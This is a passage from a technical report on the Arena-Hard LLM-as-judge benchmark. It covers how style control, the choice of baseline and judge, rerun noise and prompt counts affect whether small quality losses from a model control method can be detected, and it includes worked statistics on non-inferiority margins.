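| o1-mini | 1,399 | 92.0% | 79.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 691 | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 541 | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4-0314 (baseline) | 423 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 354 | 37.9% | 49.7% |

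Style control moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from third place to first and o1-mini from first to fourth. Li and colleagues also found that style control removed the advantage a model gained when told to write in more detail.

### What the adjusted score means

The published scores do not quite fit the usual interpretation of the adjusted score, which is that it shows how a model would do if its answers matched the baseline's in length and formatting. Claude 3 Opus wrote longer answers than the baseline, so removing the advantage of length should have lowered its score, but its score rose by 5 points. Differences in formatting could explain a single case, but 16 models that appear on both leaderboards averaged between 430 and 552 tokens, more than the baseline's 423, and all their scores rose.

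The likely cause is the rescaling step. Rescaling a feature normally means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. After that, a $z$ of 0 means that the length difference between two answers is average for the models on the leaderboard, not that the answers are equally long. Most of those models wrote longer answers than GPT-4-0314, the baseline. Claude 3 Opus's answers were also longer than the baseline's, but shorter than those of many other models.

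This matters little when a researcher compares two tested models, because the subtraction changes both strengths by the same amount. It matters more when the researcher compares a model with the baseline, because an adjusted score just above 50% does not prove that the model would beat the baseline with answers of the same length.

A bigger problem is that length and quality are hard to separate. An answer may be longer because it repeats itself, or because it includes a test for the code and a warning about a common mistake. Style control removes the average advantage of length in both cases, so it can take away credit for useful content.

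With the same assumptions as before, suppose a method halves the length of answers to 200 tokens, the baseline's answers have 400, and the judge gives the shorter answers a win rate of 40%. The relative difference is −200/600, or −0.33, so $z_{\text{length}}$ is −1.67 and the length term is −0.5. A win rate of 40% corresponds to a total lead of −0.41. Removing the length term leaves a strength of 0.09, which corresponds to an adjusted score of 52%.

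A paper could therefore use the same verdicts to report either that the halved answers lose to the baseline's or that they are slightly better. The 40% reflects how the judge rated the answers users would get. The 52% suggests that the answers did no worse than their length would predict, but it can't show whether they left out something users needed. A researcher studying length control should report both.

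### Which scores can be compared?

The table below lists the standard baselines and judges.

| Prompt set | Baseline | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| v0.1 (500 prompts) | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| v2.0, hard prompts (500) | o3-mini | GPT-4.1 by default in the code; Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard |
| v2.0, creative writing (250) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 by default in the code; Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard |

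The official setup for v2.0 also includes style control, according to the documentation that Yorke cites. A researcher who runs the code with its default judge and reports the plain win rate therefore uses a different judge from the official leaderboard and omits style control.

Changing the baseline can change a model's score substantially, even if the model's answers stay the same. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons against an old baseline, and a new baseline wins 80% against the old one. The model's odds against the old baseline are 1.5 to 1, and the new baseline's are 4 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that the tested model's odds against the new baseline are 1.5/4, or 0.375 to 1, so its win rate would fall from 60% to 27%.

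This calculation can't reliably convert v0.1 scores into v2.0 scores. The two versions have different prompts and baselines. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that preferences are consistent, but Kargi and Salinas point out that LLM judges can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When they do, changing the baseline can change the order of the models.

The baseline also determines how visible a loss of quality is. Suppose a control method lowers a model's strength by 0.5. The model's score would fall by 12 points if it started at 50%, by only 3 points if it started at 95%, and by about 1 point if it started at 3%. The benchmark is therefore most useful when the tested model and the baseline are roughly equal.

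The choice of judge can matter just as much. Kargi and Salinas report that Gemini 2.5 scores 79.0% on Arena-Hard with one judge and 49.1% with another, dropping from second place to eighth. The published margins of error are only 2 and 2.5 points because they don't cover the choice of judge. Gemini 2.5 is also the judge on the official v2.0 leaderboard, so a bias toward its own answers may partly explain the gap. Even without that bias, one judge may give "significantly better" verdicts more readily than another, and each of those counts three times.

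Scores are comparable when the whole setup is the same. As a check, Yorke scored GPT-4.1 mini the way Arena-Hard does, with the usual weights, style control and GPT-4.1 as the judge, and got 48.0%, close to the published 48.6%.

To test a claim about a control method, researchers should therefore score the original and modified models with the same prompts, baseline, judge, judge instructions and scoring rules. Taking the original model's score from an old leaderboard is risky even if the judge has the same name. Most leaderboards use judges that only their developers can run, and Kargi and Salinas warn that a developer can withdraw such a model or update it without notice. If either has happened, researchers have to run both models again with a judge that is still available.

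## Does the score track what people prefer?

In 2024, Arena-Hard v0.1 ranked 20 language models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena's visitors did. There is less evidence for v2.0, and it is less favorable. Most of this research compares different models, whereas a controllability study usually compares two versions of the same model, which is a harder test for the judge.

Most of these comparisons use Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is calculated from visitors' votes, as the standard. The ranking is an imperfect measure of quality, because visitors can miss a bug in code they never run, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that some companies had unfair advantages on the site. But it shows which answers a very large number of people chose.

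### Measuring agreement with human votes

Researchers often compare rankings with the Spearman correlation, which doesn't account for uncertainty in the scores. If two models are a tenth of a point apart and the margins of error are wide, their order still affects the correlation as if it were certain. Li and colleagues therefore used three further measures. The scores in the examples below come from the leaderboard LMSYS published in April 2024.

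Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Claude 3 Sonnet's interval ran from 44.7% to 49.0% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 38.7% to 44.0%. These do not overlap, so the pair counts as separated. Llama 3 70B's interval, from 38.6% to 43.5%, overlaps most of Haiku's, so that pair does not count. Separability does not depend on human votes, so a benchmark could have high separability and still rank the models in the wrong order.

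Agreement with confidence does use the votes, but only for pairs of models that voters separate. If voters clearly prefer Sonnet to Haiku, for example, the benchmark gets 1 point for also separating them with Sonnet ahead, 0 for overlapping intervals, and −1 for separating them with Haiku ahead. The agreement is the average over all such pairs, so 93 correct, 2 reversed and 5 undecided pairs would give 91%. Agreement can be higher than separability because it leaves out the pairs that voters can't separate.

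The pair rank Brier score treats the benchmark as a forecaster. The bootstrap gives each model a mean score $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, and from these the method calculates the probability that model A is better than model B:

$$p=\Phi\left(\frac{m_A-m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The penalty for the pair is $(1-p)^2$ if voters rank A higher and $p^2$ if they rank B higher. The Brier score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A benchmark that gave every pair a probability of 50% would get 0.25.

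Haiku scores 41.5% and Llama 3 70B scores 41.1%, which gives a probability of about 0.59 that Haiku is better. The penalty for this forecast is 0.17 if voters agree and 0.35 if they don't. A forecast of 0.99 would have a penalty of almost zero if it were right but 0.98 if it were wrong, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

### The 2024 validation

Li and colleagues report a separability of 87.4%, an agreement of 90.9% and a Spearman correlation of 93.2% for 20 models. LMSYS's figures from two months earlier differ slightly. The table gives both sets of figures, along with LMSYS's results for two older benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2.0 results are for the length-adjusted version.

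| Measure | MT-Bench (April) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (April) | Arena-Hard v0.1 (April) | Arena-Hard v0.1 (paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Agreement with confidence | 26.1% | 81.2% | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| Spearman correlation | 91.3% | 90.8% | 94.1% | 93.2% |

Twenty models form 190 pairs. Arena-Hard could confidently tell the two models apart in 166 of those pairs, AlpacaEval in 158 and MT-Bench in only 43. MT-Bench still put the models in roughly the right order, and its Spearman correlation was almost as high as Arena-Hard's. But a researcher who used MT-Bench to check a control method would probably find "no significant difference" even if the method had done moderate damage.

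The Brier scores in LMSYS's post (lower is better) were 0.07 for Arena-Hard, 0.09 for MT-Bench and 0.11 for AlpacaEval. MT-Bench scored better than AlpacaEval because few of its predictions were confident, so few were confidently wrong. LMSYS also calculated a score of 0.08 for a random sample of 20,000 human votes on the same models, so Arena-Hard predicted the full human ranking about as well as that sample did.

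*LiveBench* (2024) describes a benchmark that scores answers against known correct ones, without an LLM judge. Its scores correlated at 0.91 with Chatbot Arena's and 0.88 with Arena-Hard's. Two GPT-4-Turbo versions did substantially better on Arena-Hard than on LiveBench, probably because Arena-Hard's judge was also a GPT-4 model.

### Where the 98.6% comes from

Papers often quote a higher figure, the "98.6% correlation with human preference rankings" in the 2025 conference abstract by Li and colleagues. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 93.2% above because it uses a different measure and a different human ranking.

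The 98.6% figure measures agreement with confidence, so the comparable plain figure is 90.9%. The human ranking behind the 98.6% includes only votes on hard English prompts. Li and colleagues also applied style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, to both the human ranking and Arena-Hard's scores. The abstract doesn't mention any of these details.

The choice of votes is a more likely reason for the high figure than style control. Arena-Hard consists of hard prompts, so its ranking should match people's votes on hard prompts better than their votes on all prompts. Li and colleagues also found 98.6% agreement without style control, with a Spearman correlation of 96.7%.

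The 98.6% figure suggests that v0.1 ranks models very well on hard English requests, while the 90.9% figure is the better guide to English requests in general. Neither figure applies to v2.0.

### How much depended on the judge

The 2024 results above use GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. When LMSYS used Claude 3 Opus instead, separability fell only from 87.4% to 83.7%, but agreement fell from 89.1% to 66.7% and the Spearman correlation from 94.2% to 77.0%. The Brier score rose from 0.07 to 0.17. Claude's judgments separated models almost as well as GPT-4-Turbo's, but the confident rankings they produced contradicted the voters far more often.

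Li and colleagues later added Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B as judges. Gemini's ranking, like GPT-4-Turbo's, was close to the voters', while Llama 3 70B's matched it about as poorly as Claude's.

Some of Claude's results were strange. It raised the score of Yi-34B, a mid-sized Chinese model, from 23.1% to 46.6%, and put an old GPT-3.5-Turbo ahead of GPT-4-0613. LMSYS read examples and found that Claude tended not to call any answer "significantly better". In code and mathematics, it often treated an error as minor when GPT-4-Turbo treated it as the reason the answer failed. Such leniency brings a weak model's score closer to the baseline's.

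The two judges' verdicts were no more than one step apart on the five-step scale in 80% of cases, but the remaining differences were enough to produce a much worse ranking.

Newer models have long since replaced all four judges, so researchers can't use these results to choose a model today. But the results show that validating a set of prompts with one judge provides little evidence about how the same prompts perform with another.

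### Has anyone validated v2.0?

No validation like the one from 2024 seems to exist for v2.0's official setup, which uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge and applies style control. The closest is *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), in which Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues had five open-weight models judge 22 models' answers to all 750 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's.

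They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and o3-mini as the baseline, tau was 0.486. About 74% of the 231 pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking, and roughly 60 pairs were reversed. This is a much weaker result than v0.1's. Tau is normally lower than the Spearman correlation for the same data, but v0.1's Spearman correlation of 93% would typically go with a tau of nearly 0.8.

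Using a single baseline explains little of the gap. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 compare every model with every other, and tau with the human ranking was still only 0.495. None of the other four judges exceeded 0.514 when they compared all pairs. The ranking that used o3-mini as the baseline had a tau of 0.948 with DeepSeek's all-pairs ranking, so the benchmark measured the judge's preferences accurately, but those preferences differed from the voters'.

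This probably underestimates agreement under the official setup. The study's five judges include none of v2.0's standard judges, and the study didn't use style control. It also took its human ranking from Chatbot Arena's general text leaderboard, whereas v2.0 contains only hard technical prompts and creative writing. In 2024, agreement was highest when the human votes were on hard prompts.

Some evidence suggests that, of the standard judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a more reliable ranking than GPT-4.1, the default. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training models with feedback, reports that the seven highest-scoring models on v2.0 were all OpenAI's when GPT-4.1 was the judge. Under that judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only slightly higher than GPT-4.1 mini, although Chatbot Arena's voters had ranked the two 1st and 34th in September 2025. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, two OpenAI models scored higher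 than Gemini itself.

Newer judges don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that already had a human vote. They used ordinary Arena prompts in many languages, so this is evidence about LLM judges rather than about Arena-Hard. They fixed their hypotheses before collecting the results and expected a median tau above 0.8.

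The table shows tau for the ranking of nine models and the results for the 23 pairs of models with a statistically clear winner in the human votes.

| Judge | Kendall's tau | Pairs with a clear winner | Same winner as the voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
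| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

The median was 0.67, so the hypothesis failed. The two larger Claude models agreed with the voters less than the small one did. They may still have been better at spotting errors, since Han and Kim measured only how closely the judges matched people's choices. When GPT-6 Luna picked a clear winner, it matched the voters' choice no more often than chance.

On single comparisons, all five judges agreed with the voters only a little more often than chance. The median Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.22. This is partly because each comparison has only one vote, and one visitor's taste is unpredictable. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena's team in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the visitor agreed only 60.6% of the time. Averaging many comparisons reduces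 this randomness, so a judge can rank models well while often disagreeing with individual voters.

Repeating a test with a judge from another company is a common safeguard, but the results are hard to interpret without human votes. When Haiku and Flash-Lite both found a clear winner, they were right on 22 of 23 pairs, the same as each judge alone. Haiku and Luna agreed on a winner for only 8 pairs and were right on 7. Adding Haiku filtered out most of Luna's mistakes but left 15 pairs without an answer.

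### Do judges follow their criteria?

A judge could rank models as people do and still ignore the criteria in its instructions. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues tested whether judges' verdicts follow from their criteria in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), using the 500 prompts of v0.1. Each of four judges compared each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

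Feuer and colleagues then used a regression to try to predict the overall verdict from the five ratings. If a judge rates an answer better on correctness and completeness and equal on everything else, it should prefer that answer overall. The table shows the share of the variation in the overall verdicts that the ratings could not explain. "With reasoning" means the judge reasoned before giving its ratings.

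| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The ratings for different criteria were also highly correlated, above 0.93 for most pairs, so models that did well on one criterion did well on nearly all of them. This would be a problem for a study of length control, because halving an answer should make it more concise and perhaps less complete, and ratings like these might not show that trade-off.

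The study is weaker evidence against Arena-Hard itself than its title suggests. Feuer and colleagues wrote their own criteria and told the judges not to answer the prompt themselves, while Arena-Hard's standard instructions require the judge to answer it. None of the four judges is standard for either version of Arena-Hard, and two are fairly small open models.

Some of the unexplained variation may also come from the method. The judges had instructions to decide how much each criterion mattered for each prompt, but the main regression uses the same weights for every prompt. A judge that sensibly gave more weight to correctness in a coding question and to style in a story would therefore look inconsistent. This could explain a moderate gap more easily than one of 90%.

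Another complication is that the software counted unreadable ratings as ties. Depending on the setup, 8% to 40% of ratings were unreadable for DeepSeek-R1-32B, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o mini. If the software could read the overall verdict but not the ratings, the judge would seem to have ignored its own criteria.

Feuer and colleagues also object to Arena-Hard's final scores. After the Bradley-Terry step, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in these scores, which the researchers take as a sign that the method hides uncertainty. But a very close fit is not surprising, because the step combines hundreds of verdicts per model into one score, which averages out most of the random variation in single verdicts, and each set contained only about a dozen models.

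Li and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Even the result for GPT-4o mini, the best of the four judges, is a reason for caution. Its ratings left about a quarter of the variation in its verdicts unexplained, and an Arena-Hard score can't show whether a model lost points for errors, missing information or something outside the criteria.

### From ranking models to comparing two versions of one

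The 20 models in the 2024 validation had scores on LMSYS's leaderboard ranging from 8.6% for Vicuna 33B to 82.6% for GPT-4-Turbo, and about five in six pairs were more than 5 points apart. But a researcher who retrains a model to halve the length of its answers on request wants to know whether its ordinary answers became slightly worse, and that difference might be 3 points or zero.

The judge's scores can agree closely with people's preferences across a wide range of models and still often put two similar models in the wrong order. The 20 scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points. Suppose people's preferences spread the models out just as widely, and the judge's score for each model has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between the judge's scores and people's preferences would still be about 0.96. But if people would place two models 3 points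 apart, the judge would order them correctly only about two times in three.

In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated Kendall's tau only for models with similar Chatbot Arena ratings and found that agreement with the voters declined sharply. They had excluded pairs that the voters couldn't separate, so uncertain human rankings alone don't explain the decline. They point out that researchers often use these benchmarks to compare versions of one pre-trained model, where close scores are most likely.

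*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports a similar problem with newer models. On three of four prompt sets, differences between ten current frontier models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores. The paper attributes this to having judges grade single answers on a scale, so Arena-Hard's pairwise comparisons may distinguish models better.

These studies compared similar models rather than two versions of one model. Two versions could be easier to compare. If a judge overrates a friendly tone, it probably overrates the original and the retrained version equally, so the error cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other.

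This only works if the control method doesn't change the tone. Many control methods change length, format or tone on purpose, and retraining can change them by accident in ordinary answers. The judge's error then differs between the two versions, and that difference becomes part of the measured effect.

In a small experiment, LMSYS told GPT-3.5-Turbo to explain things in as much detail as possible and compared the results with the same model's normal answers. The instruction raised the model's score by 6.7 points with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and by 12.8 points with Claude 3 Opus. LMSYS noted that the detailed answers might have been more helpful, but the experiment included no human votes to show how much of the gain reflected people's preferences.

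Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a natural baseline where one exists, such as an existing training method when a paper proposes a similar new one. For the halving method, the judge would compare the retrained model's ordinary answers directly with the original's, instead of comparing both with o3-mini's. This would remove the error that comes from comparing each version with a third model, but the result would still depend on the judge's preferences.

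The best way to check the judge's taste is to have people compare a sample of the same answers. Detecting large differences needn't take many votes. In Han and Kim's data, 23 pairs of models had a winner with at least 60% of the human vote. A random sample of 25 votes was enough to identify the winner reliably for 15 pairs, 50 votes for another seven, and 100 for the last one. Detecting a loss of 2 or 3 points would take far more votes, but even a small sample could show that the judge and the readers disagree about a method's main effect.

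## How small a loss of quality can the benchmark detect?

On 500 prompts, Arena-Hard will usually detect a loss of 5 percentage points but will miss a real loss of 3 points about half the time. Both figures are rough because they depend on how much two versions' scores differ from prompt to prompt. The uncertainty comes partly from the limited number of prompts and partly from the judge, which can give different verdicts on the same two answers.

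### What happens when the same judge runs again?

Yorke isolated the judge's part by keeping the answers fixed. Each of v2.0's 500 hard prompts came with one answer from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini, and GPT-4.1 judged every pair under eight setups. These combine three choices:

- the usual Arena-Hard criteria, or a version that puts accuracy first
- reasoning followed by a verdict, or a verdict alone
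- no description of the task, or a sentence that describes it as coding assistance

The default setup has the usual criteria, reasoning and no description. Yorke ran it three times and the other seven setups twice each, for a total of 17 runs of 1,000 judgments, all on one day in October 2026. The judge was a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model always choose the most probable next token. In theory, identical runs should then give identical verdicts, but the outputs of models on commercial servers still vary, possibly because of tiny rounding differences when a server processes many requests together.

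GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100 in the three default runs. Although the total moved by only about one point, 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a loss and a tie from one run to another (the test-retest disagreement). Yorke spaced the five verdicts evenly, but Arena-Hard's own weights led to the same conclusions.

The total was stable because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favor of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favor of o3-mini. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Close calls were the least stable. On a rerun, 43.4% of exact ties changed, compared with about 5% of strong preferences.

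Some of the unstable verdicts were about facts rather than taste. One prompt was a programming-contest problem with three worked examples, so Yorke could test both models' programs on them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three. In a run from May 2026, the judge decisively preferred the program that failed. When Yorke repeated the run in August, the judge preferred the one that passed.

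A one-point change in score can still alter a model's rank. Yorke used Arena-Hard's own scoring to place the three default runs among the benchmark's published results for 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28; its rank moved because several models scored within about two points of it. The 95% interval for the difference between the first two runs was 0.05 to 2.39 points, which excludes zero. By the usual standard, this would count as a significant improvement, even though nothing had changed between the runs. With three runs to compare, the chance of at least one such false alarm is roughly one in eight.

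Other judges can be much more consistent. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on v0.1, with answers from ten models. Two runs disagreed on 4.9% of verdicts with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 5.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% with Claude Haiku 4.5. No rerun changed whether a model beat the baseline overall.

Differences between the two studies could explain much of the gap. Yorke deliberately chose two models that performed almost equally well, which produces many close comparisons, and combined two verdicts into each outcome. Ayyagari used one verdict per outcome and compared recent models with the much older GPT-4-0314. A study of two versions of one model will probably be more like Yorke's, because the two versions' answers are likely to be similar in quality.

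### What happens when the judge or its instructions change?

The table shows all eight of Yorke's setups. The middle columns compare each setup with the default, which averaged 53.45 points.

| Setup | Change in score | Prompts with a different outcome | Test-retest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | – | 21.2% |
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
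| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% |
| Verdict only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% |
| Verdict only, coding description | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% |
| Verdict only, accuracy first | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% |
| Verdict only, accuracy first, coding description | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% |

The verdict-only judges are the most repeatable, but that doesn't make them the best. They called a tie on 41% to 53% of prompts, far more often than the default judge. A judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly repeatable but would never detect a loss of quality.

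Putting accuracy first hardly changed the total, but the share of outcomes that changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than the average between reruns of the two setups. For the coding description, the share was 3.8 points higher than between reruns, mostly because of the mathematics prompts, for which the description was wrong. Only 26.4% of prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

The four-point drop shows why both versions of a model need the same setup. Someone who scored the original model with the default judge and the modified model with a verdict-only judge could report a four-point loss that the control method didn't cause.

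Yorke also replaced GPT-4.1 with two other judges, using the default instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts but the total by only 0.18 points, so the overall comparison between the two models would have been almost the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 35.0% of outcomes and lowered the total by 3.97 points.

These swaps are weaker evidence than the main experiment. Yorke ran each new judge only once, in May, and the only unchanged GPT-4.1 run to compare them with dates from August, by which time the model behind that name may have changed. Gemini ran with its internal reasoning switched off and Claude had a much lower output length limit, which may explain some of the differences. Yorke also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped after 129 prompts because of cost and rate limits. On the 123 prompts that could be compared, it lowered the score by 2.34 points.

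### What does JudgeArena add?

JudgeArena, released by Lushtaku and colleagues in August 2026, makes it easier to keep the setup constant. The software runs Arena-Hard v0.1 and v2.0, among other benchmarks, with any judge that is available locally or through a supported service. If researchers run an open model on their own computer as the judge, no company can withdraw or update it halfway through a project.

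For every run, JudgeArena saves the command, the judge's instructions, the software versions and a table with the result of each comparison. With the tables from two runs, a reader can count the prompts whose results changed and calculate a proper interval for the difference in total scores, neither of which is possible from the total scores alone.

JudgeArena's scores aren't comparable with the official leaderboard. By default, its judge gives each answer a rating from 0 to 10 instead of choosing one of the five verdicts. The software then converts the two ratings, $s_A$ and $s_B$, into a probability that answer B is better:

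$$P(B\text{ is better})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3(s_B-s_A)}}$$

Ratings of 6 and 8, for example, give the second answer a probability of 65%. This doesn't matter when a researcher scores both versions of a model the same way.

Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge that saving the settings can't make every run identical, because calculations on graphics processors vary slightly. They also warn that researchers could adjust the judge until their own method looks good, and suggest publishing the settings to prevent this. Publishing them would let others repeat the reported run but wouldn't reveal any runs the researchers had discarded. Choosing the judge before seeing any results is a better safeguard.

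### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of no loss

Papers often claim that a change preserves quality because the scores before and after it do not differ significantly. This can mean that the two versions are equally good, or that the test was too small to detect a difference. With only five prompts, almost any method would show no significant loss of quality.

Researchers should test whether the results rule out a loss of quality large enough to matter. They first choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will treat as negligible. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) then takes as the hypothesis to reject that the new model is unacceptably worse, instead of the usual hypothesis that the models are equally good. Having too little data therefore makes it harder, not easier, to claim that quality was preserved.

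Suppose the margin is 2 points and the observed difference is zero, with a 95% interval from −3.1 to +3.1. The difference isn't significant, but the results are compatible with a loss of 3 points, so they don't show non-inferiority.

The margin has to reflect what users would notice. On Yorke's evenly spaced scale, a loss of 2 points on 500 prompts could mean that 40 answers became one step worse, for example from slightly better than the baseline's answer to tied with it, or that 10 answers went from significantly better to significantly worse. Many people would accept the first loss but not the second, so a paper should also report how many answers got much worse. It should compare that count with one from a rerun in which nothing was changed, because some verdicts will change even then.

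The researcher also has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any result passes if the margin is wide enough. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of models that make decisions, fixed a 2-point margin for accuracy in advance. *PRISM* (2026), a study of methods that alter a model's internal activations, reports that all five differences it checked were within 7 points. It adds that a reviewer suggested this margin after the main results were known, and that nobody had established that a 7-point difference is negligible. The check is therefore weaker evidence than a planned test.

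Planned margins seem to be rare. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. Such claims are much like the claim that a control method preserves quality. None came with a margin stated in advance or with released per-question results from the tests behind it.

Singh also compared models question by question in 1,707 pairs of published results. The number of answers that changed between right and wrong was typically about five times the number implied by the net change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 pairs with equal accuracy, the two models got different questions right. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that a change did not affect a model's behavior, even on tests with an answer key and no LLM judge.

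### How many prompts does it take?

The earlier example was a model retrained to halve the length of its answers on request. To check whether its ordinary answers got worse, a researcher scores it and the original model against the standard baseline.

The original and the retrained model each get a score between 0 and 1 on every prompt. An answer that is slightly better than the baseline's in both orders scores 0.75, and a tie in both orders scores 0.5. If the original gets 0.75 and the retrained model gets 0.5, the paired difference is −0.25. The change in quality is the average of these differences across all prompts.

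Paired differences give a more precise estimate because the same prompts are often hard for both models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance. Singh found that, with typical results, a test of compressed models would need about four times as many questions if it ignored the pairing.

Assume that the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.35. This is an illustrative value rather than a measurement, and it leaves out rerun noise for now. With 500 prompts, the 95% interval extends on each side of the observed difference by

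$$1.96\times\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{500}}\approx 0.031$$

or 3.1 points. With 250 prompts, the number in v2.0's creative writing set, it extends by 4.3 points.

To exclude a loss as large as the margin $m$, the observed difference $\bar d$ has to satisfy

$$\bar d-1.645\times\frac{0.35}{\sqrt n}>-m$$

With the factor 1.645, a model whose true loss is exactly $m$ has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the observed difference is zero and the margin $m$ is 2 points, passing requires about 830 prompts.

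Planning for 830 prompts would be a mistake, though. Even if the two versions are equally good, the observed difference will be negative about half the time, and the test will then fail. For a 90% chance of passing, the researcher has to replace 1.645 with 1.645 + 1.282:

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+1.282)\times 0.35}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 2{,}600$$

Rerun noise increases these numbers. The intervals that Yorke reports for differences between identical runs imply a standard deviation of about 0.13 per prompt. If the two sources of variation are independent, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.35^2+0.13^2}$, or about 0.37.

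| Under the assumptions above | Without rerun noise | With rerun noise |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval with 500 prompts | ±3.1 points | ±3.3 points |
| 95% interval with 250 prompts | ±4.3 points | ±4.6 points |
| Prompts needed to exclude a 2-point loss if the observed difference is zero | 830 | 950 |
| Prompts needed for a 90% chance of excluding it if the true difference is zero | 2,600 | 3,000 |

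A researcher who calculates the standard deviation from their own single runs shouldn't add rerun noise again, because those results already contain it.

Even all 750 prompts in v2.0 are far fewer than the 2,600 required. With no rerun noise, the smallest loss that the researcher has a 90% chance of ruling out is 4.6 points with 500 prompts and 3.7 points with 750. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* allows only a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing a model, rather than 5%. That standard would raise the requirements from 830 and 2,600 prompts to about 1,180 and 3,220.

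The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. If the retraining barely changed the model's ordinary answers and the standard deviation was 0.2, about 270 and 860 prompts would be enough without rerun noise, or about 390 and 1,200 with it. A small pilot run is the best way to find out which case applies.

The number of prompts needed also depends on the true difference between the models. If the retrained model really is 1 point worse, then under the original assumptions, it takes about 10,500 prompts to have a 90% chance of showing that the loss is smaller than the 2-point margin. A researcher who expects a small loss should plan for this or justify a wider margin.

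Running the judge several times helps less than adding prompts. With 500 prompts, averaging three runs would narrow the interval only from ±3.3 to about ±3.1 points. Similarly, in Ayyagari's results for a ten-model leaderboard with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the data could not separate six of the nine pairs of neighboring models, and a perfectly consistent judge would have left the same number unresolved.

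The tested model also adds noise, because it can give a different answer each time. Yorke and Ayyagari both kept the answers fixed, so their figures exclude this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends averaging over several answers to each question. In one of its examples, averaging over five successive training checkpoints raised a difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

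More prompts are available. Arena-Hard versions 0.1 and 2.0 have 1,250 between them, and BenchBuilder found more than 4,500 suitable ones in WildChat. Judging the answers need not be expensive. In tests by Lushtaku and colleagues, the open model Gemma 4 31B cost $0.25 per 1,000 judgments and agreed with human votes about as well as Gemini 3.1 Flash did. At that price, judging two versions of a model on 3,000 prompts in both orders would cost $3, although Arena-Hard's longer answers would probably raise the cost. The larger set of prompts would no longer be standard Arena-Hard, but that matters little when comparing two versions of a model.

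A researcher who has trained only one model with a method cannot show that the method is safe in general, however many prompts they use. In Singh's experiment, changing the random sample of text used to prepare the compressed models reversed which of two compression methods did better in five of eight comparisons. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns against treating many measurements from one run as independent experiments. Testing one model retrained with the halving method on 3,000 prompts measures that model precisely, but a claim about the method needs several models, each retrained with a different random seed.

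### Should the judge compare both versions with the baseline or with each other?

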